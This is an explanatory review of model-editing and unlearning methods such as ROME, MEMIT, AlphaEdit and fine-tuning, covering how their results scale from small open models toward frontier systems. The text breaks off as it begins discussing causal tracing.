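# How well model-editing and unlearning results from small models transfer to frontier systems

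## Editing, unlearning and what it means for a result to transfer

Model editing and machine unlearning change what a trained language model knows without retraining it from scratch. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly when asked about it. Editing replaces one answer with another, while unlearning tries to leave the model as it would have been if it had never been trained on certain material.

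Researchers develop editing and unlearning methods mostly on models with a few billion parameters, because anyone can download such models and run them on one or two chips. Frontier systems, meaning the most capable models of their time together with the search and other tools they use, are larger, have been trained on more text, and have gone through training stages that most test models skip. How much of a small-model result would transfer to them depends partly on which aspect of the result one hopes to reproduce.

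### Inside a language model

A model's weights, or parameters, are its adjustable numbers. To set them, a developer runs the model over a text and compares its prediction for each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that follows. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. This first and longest stage, called pretraining, continues for billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and facts during this stage, all stored in the same weights. Changing a single fact is a research problem because there is no separate table of capitals or prime ministers that an engineer could correct.

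Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one plan. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Each token enters the bottom of the stack as a list of several thousand numbers, and a prediction comes out at the top. The list, as it stands at any point on the way up, is the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes two corrections, one after the other, and adds them to the running total (x is the list, and some rescaling is left out):

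x → x + attention(x)

x → x + MLP(x)

Attention moves information between tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the model predicts the next word at "of", and attention brings information there that earlier layers computed at "Tower". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix of weights, the up-projection, to get a longer list. It then applies a simple function that pushes many entries toward zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to restore the original length. This is often described as a lookup. Entries in the longer list respond to patterns, such as a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and the down-projection determines what the layer adds in response, such as something that favors "Paris". Many editing methods rely on this description and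 change the down-projection, though researchers dispute how accurate the description is.

### Changing an answer

Suppose a country elects a new prime minister. A chatbot whose pretraining ended before the election will go on naming the old one, and its developer would like to correct that answer without spending months on a new model. This is a typical job for model editing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the aim as a condition on the model before the edit, f, and the model after it, f′. If the edit is to attach the new answer y to some prompt, then

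f′(x) = y for every input x within the scope of the edit, and f′(x) = f(x) for every other input.

An edit's scope includes the prompt used to make it and equivalent prompts, such as "Who heads the government?" Efficacy, which Yao and colleagues call reliability, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. Generalization is the same share measured on rephrased prompts. Locality is the share of answers to unrelated prompts that stay the same.

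Efficacy, generalization and locality each mean little alone. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using a standard set of counterfactual edits. Plain fine-tuning (further training, here of a single layer on the new fact) reached an efficacy of 99.9% and a generalization of 97.5%, but its locality was 1%, meaning that nearly every unrelated answer changed too. A method called KE had a locality of 94% but an efficacy of only 13%, so it preserved unrelated facts largely because it changed very little at all. Developers can also train for the measures directly. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes adding edited prompts with random words in front to the training data to help generalization, and random facts that should stay unchanged to protect locality.

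Generalization in this sense is narrow because it covers only rephrasings of the same question. Someone who learns that there is a new prime minister can also say where the prime minister went to school. Yao and colleagues tested such one-step consequences separately. On a model of 20 billion parameters, the editing method ROME got about half of them right, compared with 95% of the rephrasings in one of the two standard test sets.

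### Taking knowledge away

In an everyday case for unlearning, a person finds that a chatbot recites her home address, picked up from a web page, and invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law. The forget set is the address and any other data that should be removed. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) follows the usual practice of treating a model retrained without the forget set as the gold standard. Retraining removes unwanted data trivially, as the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) observes, but it is too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, so almost every method in use approximates it.

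The simplest approximation runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, which is

L = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

a sum that is small when the model finds each token probable. Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to raise L on the forget set. Lizzo and Heck call it notoriously unstable at scale, and later methods add a term that holds the loss down on the retain set or that limits how far the model can move.

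Suriyakumar and colleagues report an example of this instability in a 13-billion-parameter model that had to unlearn a set of BBC news articles. Gradient ascent reduced the model's score on questions about the forget set to zero, but it also reduced the score on the retain set to zero. The retrained model scored 38 on the forget set and 46 on the retain set. Zero was the wrong target for the forget set because a model that has not seen an article can still answer some questions about it from general knowledge or by guessing.

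A low score on the forget set could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it has become hard to reach. To find out which, researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model a little further on related data and measure how much comes back. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study of removable network parts in models of up to 5 billion parameters, used about half a million tokens for this test at every model size. If the score jumps after so little training, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The amount of data matters because enough of it would teach the knowledge even to a model that never had it.

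### What might transfer

"Does it scale?" runs together at least four questions, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, a result transfers if the method works at all on a larger model. A method can fail this test for reasons other than size. ROME is a locate-then-edit method, which finds layers that seem to hold a fact and then changes the weights there. On a standard set of factual questions, Yao and colleagues measured its efficacy at 99% on GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 22% on OPT-13B and 99% on GPT-NeoX-20B. ROME did poorly on OPT-13B because it has to invert a matrix that has no inverse in that model. Tests on only the two smaller models would have wrongly suggested that size caused the failure.

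A developer choosing among several methods also needs to know whether their ranking transfers. In the same tests, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once, matched ROME at 99% on GPT-J. On GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT fell to 77% while ROME stayed at 99%. Rankings can also be wrong from the start. Fine-tuning outperformed the specialized editing methods once Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, ran it in the ordinary way, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Editing researchers had long treated it as a weak baseline. A more general reason to doubt small-model rankings is that many innovations in AI training help little, or even do harm, at small scale and help more as compute grows, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson is writing about training models,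 not editing them, but if the same holds for editing and unlearning, small-model comparisons will sometimes have discarded the method that would have done best on a large model.

The settings of an editing method are the least likely part of a result to transfer. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports searching for the range of layers to change, the token at which to make the change, and the learning rate (the size of each step). Yang and colleagues found that the best layer to fine-tune was 22 in one model, 23 in another and 6 in a third, though all three had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Since the best layer differs between models of similar size, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a model with 80 layers. A rule for finding the best setting can carry over. For pretraining, the Qwen Team fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size as functions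 of model size and data, using dense models of 44 million to 14 billion parameters. The evidence does not rule out an equally systematic rule for choosing which layers to edit, but the three models above suggest that a fixed fraction of the depth will not work, since layer 6 is early in the network and layers 22 and 23 are late.

Finally, a claim of transfer can rest on a trend. Nobody has tested the large model, and the claim is that a curve measured on smaller models continues. This kind of claim requires the most trust, because it needs several model sizes that differ in nothing else and some reason to think the curve will not bend. The first condition is hard to meet. The Qwen Team describes one corpus of 18 trillion tokens for the whole Qwen2.5 series. If every model saw all of it, the 7-billion-parameter model had about 2,600 tokens per parameter and the 72-billion-parameter model had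 250. In that case, a trend from the smaller model to the larger one reflects both more parameters and less training data per parameter.

### How frontier systems differ from test models

A frontier system may differ from the model in the experiment in tokens per parameter as well as in size. Researchers who train their own models often stop at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Companies that expect to serve a model to millions of people have a reason to go well beyond that, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A fact that appears in many more training documents may well be stored more firmly in the weights, or in more places.

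Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, as the Qwen Team describe their own, a set of parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, replaces each feed-forward layer, and a router sends every token to a few of them. An editing method designed to change the down-projection in layer 6 then has many down-projections to choose from, and the router may send the tokens of a rephrased question to different experts.

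After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and which developers now use heavily to teach step-by-step reasoning. This stage can have a large effect on ability, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it at all (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's article that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. This matters for unlearning because a model that can no longer recall an answer may still be able to work it out.

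Even if a developer removes a recipe from the weights completely, a model with web search can still look it up. Tests on a model without tools don't measure this risk.

The last difference, which may matter most for unlearning, is where the knowledge came from. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Since these authors do not appear in any model's pretraining data, experimenters add them by fine-tuning just before they try to remove them. The BBC articles in the experiment above also date from after the model's pretraining. In both cases, experimenters can produce the gold standard for comparison, a model never trained on the forget set, by repeating the short fine-tuning without that set. But a frontier system learns a home address or a fact about virology during pretraining, mixed with everything else. No retrained model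 exists to compare with for such knowledge, so the best measure of success at small scale is unavailable at large scale, whether or not the method itself still works.

### The distance in compute

Parameter counts alone give a poor idea of how far the experiments are from the frontier. Training compute is better, and there is a simple rule for it. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way up through the network, and in about twice as many operations on the way back, when the training program computes the changes. That makes six:

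training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model one counts only the parameters that are active for a given token.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. At the same ratio, their largest model, with 5 billion parameters, would need 100 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 3 × 10²¹ operations for that model and about 7.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 under 10²⁶.

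| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Factor short of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 33,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (if it saw the full corpus) | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 13 |

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the bound of 10²⁶ applies to "most" models and includes reinforcement learning. The figures in the table cover pretraining only. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov takes the exceptions to be Anthropic's largest models. Nesov guesses that the company's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and used 60 training tokens per active parameter, which by the rule above comes to 7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is an outsider's estimate, but it fits the bound. Training methods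 have improved a great deal since Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so equal compute would not mean equal ability, and a factor of 13 in operations understates how far Qwen2.5-72B is from a frontier model of 2026.

Even so, there is a large gap in compute between the first row of the table and the other two. The model with 7 billion parameters took about 250 times as much compute as the one with 5 billion, despite their similar size. The gap arises because anyone who edits an open model, one whose weights are free to download, starts from pretraining that a company has already done. The experiment itself adds very little compute. Half a million tokens of further training on a model with 72 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 36 million of what the pretraining took. Researchers who want to leave knowledge out of the training data, or to confine it to a removable part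 of the network, cannot start from someone else's model. They have to do the pretraining themselves, often several times for comparison.

Memory also limits studies of finished models. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the standard unlearning methods would not run on a 70-billion-parameter model with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Conventional training keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter it changes, so 70 billion parameters take 1.1 terabytes, which is about all the memory the eight chips have, before any text is loaded. Methods that change only a small part of the network need far less. As of mid-2025, Suriyakumar and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had run these standard methods on a model larger than 7 billion parameters, so much of the unlearning literature used models far smaller than the largest open ones available.

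Studies that train models from scratch have to rely on trends instead. Roland and colleagues' models range from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute rises across that range from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, a factor of 10,000. Reaching the frontier, at 10²⁶ operations, would take a further factor of 33,000. A curve fitted to their whole range would therefore have to be extended by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the 4 it covers.

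## Writing facts into the weights, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters

Researchers have tested editing on models ranging from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, to Qwen2.5-72B. But they used a different kind of method on the largest models than on the smallest, and few experiments test a single method across the whole range.

### How ROME writes one fact

Most later editing methods either extend ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) or compete with it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues treat the down-projection matrix W of one MLP layer as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is the list of numbers that enters W, and the value v = Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. At the last token of a name such as "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries facts about it. One matrix can hold many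 such pairs, with a small error in each.

Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The editor first finds the subject's key, k. It runs short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and records k at the last token of the name, in a layer that Meng and colleagues chose by causal tracing (the next section discusses whether that is a good way to choose). The words before the name alter k slightly, so the editor averages k over 50 random openings.

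Next comes the new value. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes "Paris" the probable continuation when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Up to this point no weight has changed. The last step changes W so that k produces v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

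The factor v − Wk is the gap between the value wanted and the value the layer gives now. The rest of the fraction is a row vector whose product with any key determines how strongly the correction applies to that key. For k itself, the product is exactly 1. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of other keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse shifts the correction toward directions that other keys seldom use. W′ changes the outputs for the sampled keys less, in total squared error, than any other matrix that maps k exactly to v.

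A toy case with keys of two numbers makes the role of C visible. Let W be the identity matrix, so that every key comes out unchanged, and let the sample hold ten other keys, nine at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). With the rows of a matrix separated by semicolons,

C = [9, 0; 0, 1].

The subject's key is k = (1, 1) and the new value is v = (1, 3), so the gap is (0, 2). C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1), its product with k is 10/9, and dividing the one by the other gives the row (0.1, 0.9). The edited matrix is

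W′ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + [0; 2] × [0.1, 0.9] = [1, 0; 0.2, 2.8].

It turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), as intended. The nine keys at (1, 0) move only slightly, to (1, 0.2), while the single key at (0, 1) moves to (0, 2.8). An editor that ignored C would use the row (0.5, 0.5) and shift all ten keys by 1, giving a total squared error of 10 instead of 3.6.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME had an efficacy of 100% and a generalization of 96.4%. For neighboring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. On GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, efficacy was 99.9%, generalization was 99.1%, and locality, the score for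 neighboring subjects, fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J matched ROME on efficacy but left only 10.3% of the neighboring facts intact.

Single edits also work on a newer model. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to make 1,000 single edits to Meta's Llama-3-8B, resetting the model between edits. Efficacy was 100%, generalization 98% and locality 86%. Together with the 99% efficacy that Yao and colleagues found on GPT-NeoX-20B, this makes the success of single ROME edits one of the better-supported results in the field for models up to 20 billion parameters. The result is modest, though, because ROME stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

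### Ten thousand facts at once

ROME's performance declines quickly when it is applied repeatedly to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that the decline on GPT-J began at 32 edits. The paper's own method, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways.

MEMIT solves for all the new facts together. If the columns of K are the new subjects' keys and the columns of R are the gaps, the change to the matrix is

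Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹,

where C is again a summary of other keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much old knowledge counts against new. ROME insists that each new key produce its value exactly. MEMIT accepts a small error on each new fact in return for less disturbance elsewhere.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it computes what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current residual stream and that target, runs the model again, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Each layer carries about a sixth of the edit, so no single matrix has to change much.

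After 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, GPT-J had an efficacy of 98.9%, a generalization of 88.6% and a locality of 73.7% (83.5% before editing). ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50% on all three, which is chance level because the test compares the probabilities of two answers. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the model could no longer write coherent text. On GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT had an efficacy of 97.2%, a generalization of 82.2% and a locality of 70.8% (81.6% before editing).

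MEMIT worked at 20 billion parameters as well as at 6 billion, but lost about six points on rephrased prompts. This result comes from one pair of models, with one choice of layers for each. It is also hard to reconcile with the 77% efficacy that Yao and colleagues measured for MEMIT on the same 20-billion-parameter model, though they used a different set of facts and possibly different settings.

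AlphaEdit, a 2025 method of the same type, protects old knowledge more strictly by permitting changes only in directions that the protected keys hardly use. In the toy case, an editor that treated the second direction as free would produce W′ = [1, 0; 0, 3]. The outputs for the nine keys at (1, 0) would stay exactly the same, and the output for the one at (0, 1) would move by 2. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three methods minimize a weighted sum of the error on the new facts and the error on the old keys, and differ only in the weights. An infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME, an infinite weight on the old keys gives AlphaEdit, and MEMIT lies between them.

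### Fine-tuning, carried up to 72 billion parameters

Researchers edited the largest models in this line of work by plain further training, the method that had done so badly on GPT-J. Yang and colleagues attributed the method's poor record to the order of training. Earlier editing researchers had trained on one fact until the model gave the new answer, then moved to the next without returning. Yang and colleagues reproduced this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 facts in five groups. By the end, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When they trained in the ordinary way, going through the whole list several times, all five groups finished at 97% or higher.

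Two further changes limited the side effects: computing each update from a batch of facts instead of a single one, and training only one matrix or one layer. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, could make 100,000 edits to Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, with nearly perfect efficacy and little loss of general ability. The two strongest competitors, RLEdit (in which a second network predicts the weight changes) and UltraEdit (which computes them directly with linear algebra), sharply reduced general ability beyond 20,000 edits.

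Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 ZsRE edits to each of four Qwen2.5 models. Efficacy was 99.2% at 7 billion parameters and between 98.6% and 99.5% at 14, 32 and 72 billion. General ability, an average over five benchmarks, changed little in most cases. In the largest test, they made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. Efficacy was 99.8%, and general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

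They describe the method as stable across this range, which is true of the prompts they trained on. But success on rephrased questions fell from 83% at 7 billion parameters to 78–79% at 14 billion and 65–70% at 32 and 72 billion. After 100,000 edits to the largest model, it was 58%. MEMIT also scored lower on this measure with GPT-NeoX-20B than with GPT-J. Larger models may memorize the exact wording of a prompt more easily, or the settings chosen for the 7-billion-parameter model may suit the other sizes less well. Yang and colleagues improved generalization in small models by adding random text before each training prompt, which raised the CounterFact score for Qwen2.5-7B from 12% to 45%. CounterFact's generalization prompts also put random text before the question, so the gain may be smaller on true paraphrases.

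Comparisons between LocFT-BF and sequential editing methods need care because LocFT-BF trains on all its edits together. If a new fact arrives, the developer adds it to the list and trains on the whole list again, or waits until several have come in. Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time and that training takes only about a third of a second per edit. Both points seem fair for a company that updates a model every week. But a method that sees all its edits together has an advantage over one that must commit to each before seeing the next, and that advantage is separate from any merits of fine-tuning.

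### Why ROME and its successors stopped short

Yang and colleagues did not test ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on larger models. They judged scaling these methods practically infeasible because of the memory and time needed to compute C and, for AlphaEdit, the matrix that picks out the free directions.

C has as many rows and columns as the key has numbers, so its size grows with the square of the key's length. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers, so C has 268 million entries. In Qwen2.5-72B, a key has 29,568 numbers and C has 874 million entries, which take up 3.5 gigabytes at four bytes each for every layer the editor changes. Computing C requires running a large sample of text through the full model. The edits are also slow. MEMIT took about 10 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B, so 100,000 edits would take eleven and a half days at that rate.

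These computing requirements are a serious burden for a university group, though 3.5 gigabytes fits easily on one modern chip and a frontier developer could meet them with little trouble. The study didn't test covariance-based editing at 72 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence that the method fails at that size.

### Moving the layer

Even with the method fixed, someone has to choose which layer to edit. The best one for Qwen2.5-7B was layer 6, which is the seventh of 28 because the count starts at zero. Searching all 80 layers of the 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues tried two shortcuts. They tried layer 6 again, and they tried the 20th layer, which is at the same relative depth (80 × 7/28 = 20).

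For their own method it mattered little. Both rules gave high efficacy at every size, and the proportional rule did better at 32 billion parameters. RLEdit and UltraEdit were much more sensitive, as their efficacy on 1,000 ZsRE edits shows:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B, same layers | Qwen2.5-14B, layers moved in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 37.3% | 8.9% | 30.5% |
| UltraEdit | 44.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
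| LocFT-BF | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so layer 6 is a quarter of the way up the smaller model but only about a seventh of the way up the larger one. If both models put together a subject's name and begin to look up facts about it at roughly the same relative depth, an edit left at layer 6 comes too early in the larger model. Fine-tuning can probably avoid this problem because gradient descent accounts for everything the later layers do with the change.

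A test of UltraEdit with only the old layers would have shown it losing almost three quarters of its efficacy when the model doubled in size, but most of that loss came from editing the wrong layer. After the layer was changed, efficacy still fell from 44% to 34%, which could be because the model was larger or because the layer was still not quite right. The proportional rule also has support from only one family of models.

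### Damage from a stream of edits

Correcting a model every time a fact changes means editing it repeatedly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) studied how repeated edits affect GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits and applied each set one edit at a time. Along the way, they tested whether the models had learned the new facts, retained the earlier edits and could still do four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

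ROME damaged the models in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models slowly lost earlier edits and neighboring facts and did a little worse on the language tasks. Then, after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all its earlier edits, fail the language tasks and become unable to learn new facts. Gupta and colleagues explain both phases by the distance between the edited layer and its original weights. They say the other layers learned in pretraining to use that layer's original output, so they work less well as it drifts and stop working after a large jump.

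The sudden collapse did not depend on earlier edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied one of these disabling edits to an unedited model, it disabled that model too, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They took this for a basic limitation of ROME. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced the collapse to irregularities in the published code, and it no longer occurred in a corrected version. Gradual drift, however, also occurs without disabling edits. MEMIT, used one edit at a time, had no disabling edits and lost about a third as many of its earlier facts as ROME did, but it still broke down on GPT-J after about 1,400 edits.

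Under MEMIT, GPT-J held its scores on the language tasks until the breakdown, whereas GPT-2 XL's scores fell throughout, and it lost the ability to detect paraphrases well before the end. GPT-J's larger size may explain the difference, but the models also differ in many other ways, and Gupta and colleagues say only that still larger models might respond differently.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of size more directly, using six Pythia models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model received up to 100 edits in a row from ROME or MEMIT and was then tested on four general benchmarks. Under ROME, scores fell more slowly in the larger models, but under MEMIT, size made no visible difference. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that larger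 models resist editing damage better.

Even the result for ROME is weaker than it looks. Pythia models do poorly on these benchmarks even before editing. They score near 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give on its four-option questions, and solve only around 5% of the grade-school mathematics problems. With so little ability to lose, their scores mainly show whether they still produce usable answers. A hundred edits is also few for MEMIT, which lasted for more than a thousand in the GPT-J experiment. The same study found that 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method reduced even 7-billion-parameter models to empty or random output. These experiments give some reason to think that size delays the damage from ROME, but they don't suggest that it prevents damage from editing in general.

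### Differences between model families

The differences between models of the same size are much larger than these faint effects of size. Yang and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an edit as successful only if the model produced the new answer when writing freely. The table gives efficacy, with the general ability score in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
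|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | (57) | (45) | (59) |
| MEMIT | 26.2% (26) | 24.3% (18) | 39.6% (48) |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% (55) | 3.3% (15) | 2.7% (16) |
| RLEdit | 66.7% (57) | 26.1% (21) | 54.6% (61) |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% (56) | 40.4% (44) | 40.1% (59) |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% (57) | 98.9% (43) | 98.9% (59) |

AlphaEdit made two thirds of the edits on Llama-3-8B with hardly any harm to the model, but it ruined Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A test on Llama-3-8B alone would have made the method look successful.

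*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, September 2026) found the opposite split between model families for the older methods, ROME and MEMIT. It applied streams of 839 to 1,301 edits to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and averaged the results over three runs. Both methods collapsed on both Llama models. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's efficacy was 6% on CounterFact and 14% on ZsRE. On Qwen3-8B, MEMIT reached 86% on CounterFact and 85% on ZsRE, and ROME reached 98% on both.

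The edits that survived on Qwen3-8B also changed the model's answers to unrelated questions. ROME's locality there was at or below 0.20, where 1 means that those answers did not change at all. AlphaEdit's results were again uneven. On Llama-3.1-8B, its efficacy was at least 98% and its locality was between 0.33 and 0.58. On Qwen3-8B, both measures were well below those of ALOE, the method that Li and colleagues propose.

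The two studies agree more than expected, given their different methods and models. MEMIT did better on the Qwen model than on the Llama models in both, while AlphaEdit got more of its edits to stick on Llama-3 models than on Qwen. Which family is easier to edit therefore depends on the method. This makes it harder to apply results to a new model, because no single correction factor works for a whole family.

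On this evidence, a model's family matters more than its size. AlphaEdit's efficacy varied by a factor of more than twenty between models of about the same size, while doubling the size from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B reduced the efficacy of RLEdit and UltraEdit by less than a quarter once the edits were moved to different layers. But the comparison is uneven, because most of the tests across families involve methods that these studies didn't run on a large model, and the only method tested at up to 72 billion parameters hardly varied between families.

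The apparent differences between model families may also partly reflect tuning. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods with their published settings where these existed, but such settings can be poor. Yoon and colleagues searched every layer of Llama-3-8B and found that ROME and MEMIT edits worked best at layer 1. They got a similar result for Llama-2-7B, for which earlier work had recommended layer 5. If editing a different layer can triple the efficacy of UltraEdit on Qwen2.5-14B, a bad default could account for much of the collapse on Llama. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to find the best layer in each model first and then run the same stream of edits on several sizes from at least two families.

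ALOE also gets consistent results, by attaching a learned gate to each edit. The edit takes effect only when the model's internal state resembles the one produced by the original request. Across all three models and three sets of facts, efficacy was at least 0.955 and locality at least 0.981. But the gates seldom open for rephrased questions, so generalization was only 0.22 to 0.47.

### What the order of edits does to the weights

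In every model family tested so far, it matters whether edits are made together or one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, whereas a version that makes all its edits in one batch still works at 10,000. Their November 2026 analysis explains the difference in terms of how far the edited matrix can move from its starting point.

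ROME and MEMIT, used one edit at a time, do not account for previous edits. Each edit can move the matrix by up to a fixed amount, so the bound on the total distance after t edits grows in proportion to t. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of past edits to the set they protect. After t edits that set is about t times as large, and the next edit can move the matrix only about 1/t as far. The bound on the total distance therefore grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which increases without limit but only as fast as the logarithm of t.

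For a single batch, however, the bound on the total distance does not depend on the number of edits. The combined correction from t facts is at most t times the correction from one, but the formula divides it by a matrix of keys that also grows in proportion to t, so the two factors of t cancel. At 10,000 edits, the logarithmic bound is about ten times this constant bound.

Liu and colleagues then derive a way to make edits one at a time and reach the same weights as a batch would. The method keeps a copy of the original model, uses it to compute every new key and value, and keeps a running total of all the keys so far. With this change, MEMIT's efficacy on Qwen3-8B was 98.8% after 1,000 successive CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same span, generalization fell from 54.4% to 49.0% and the MMLU score from 72.5 to 70.5. The three kinds of method ranked in the same order on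 GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

The bounds assume that keys and gaps stay below some fixed length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails near a collapse, because larger weights produce longer keys. The theory therefore describes the slow drift better than the final explosion. The match with a batch is exact only if the editor changes one layer or treats each layer independently, and standard MEMIT does neither.

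An earlier experiment seems to contradict the advice to edit in batches. Yoon and colleagues used MEMIT to make 4,096 edits to Llama-3-8B and got the worst overall result from a single batch of 4,096 and the best from four batches of 1,024. They had chosen the constant that balances old knowledge against new in trial runs with batches of 1,024, which may have favored that size. The largest batch protected neighboring facts better, as the analysis suggested, but did worse on efficacy and generalization. A batch gives the best solution to Liu and colleagues' equation, but that equation is a proxy for good behavior, and someone still has to choose its constant.

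None of their experiments goes above 8 billion parameters, but the number of parameters does not appear in the bounds. The bounds depend on the length of the keys, the size of the gaps and how thoroughly the existing keys cover every direction. A developer can measure all of these in a model of any size before editing it. Measuring them in Llama and Qwen models would directly test whether they explain why the same editor ruins one but not the other.

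## Whether finding where a fact is stored shows where to edit it

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit by first looking for where the model recalls the fact. If that approach is sound, researchers could also use it on a larger model by tracing where that model recalls facts and editing those layers. But since 2023 they have disputed whether the approach is sound even for small models.

### Three runs of one prompt

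Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing together with ROME. The method runs a model on the same prompt three times. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J.

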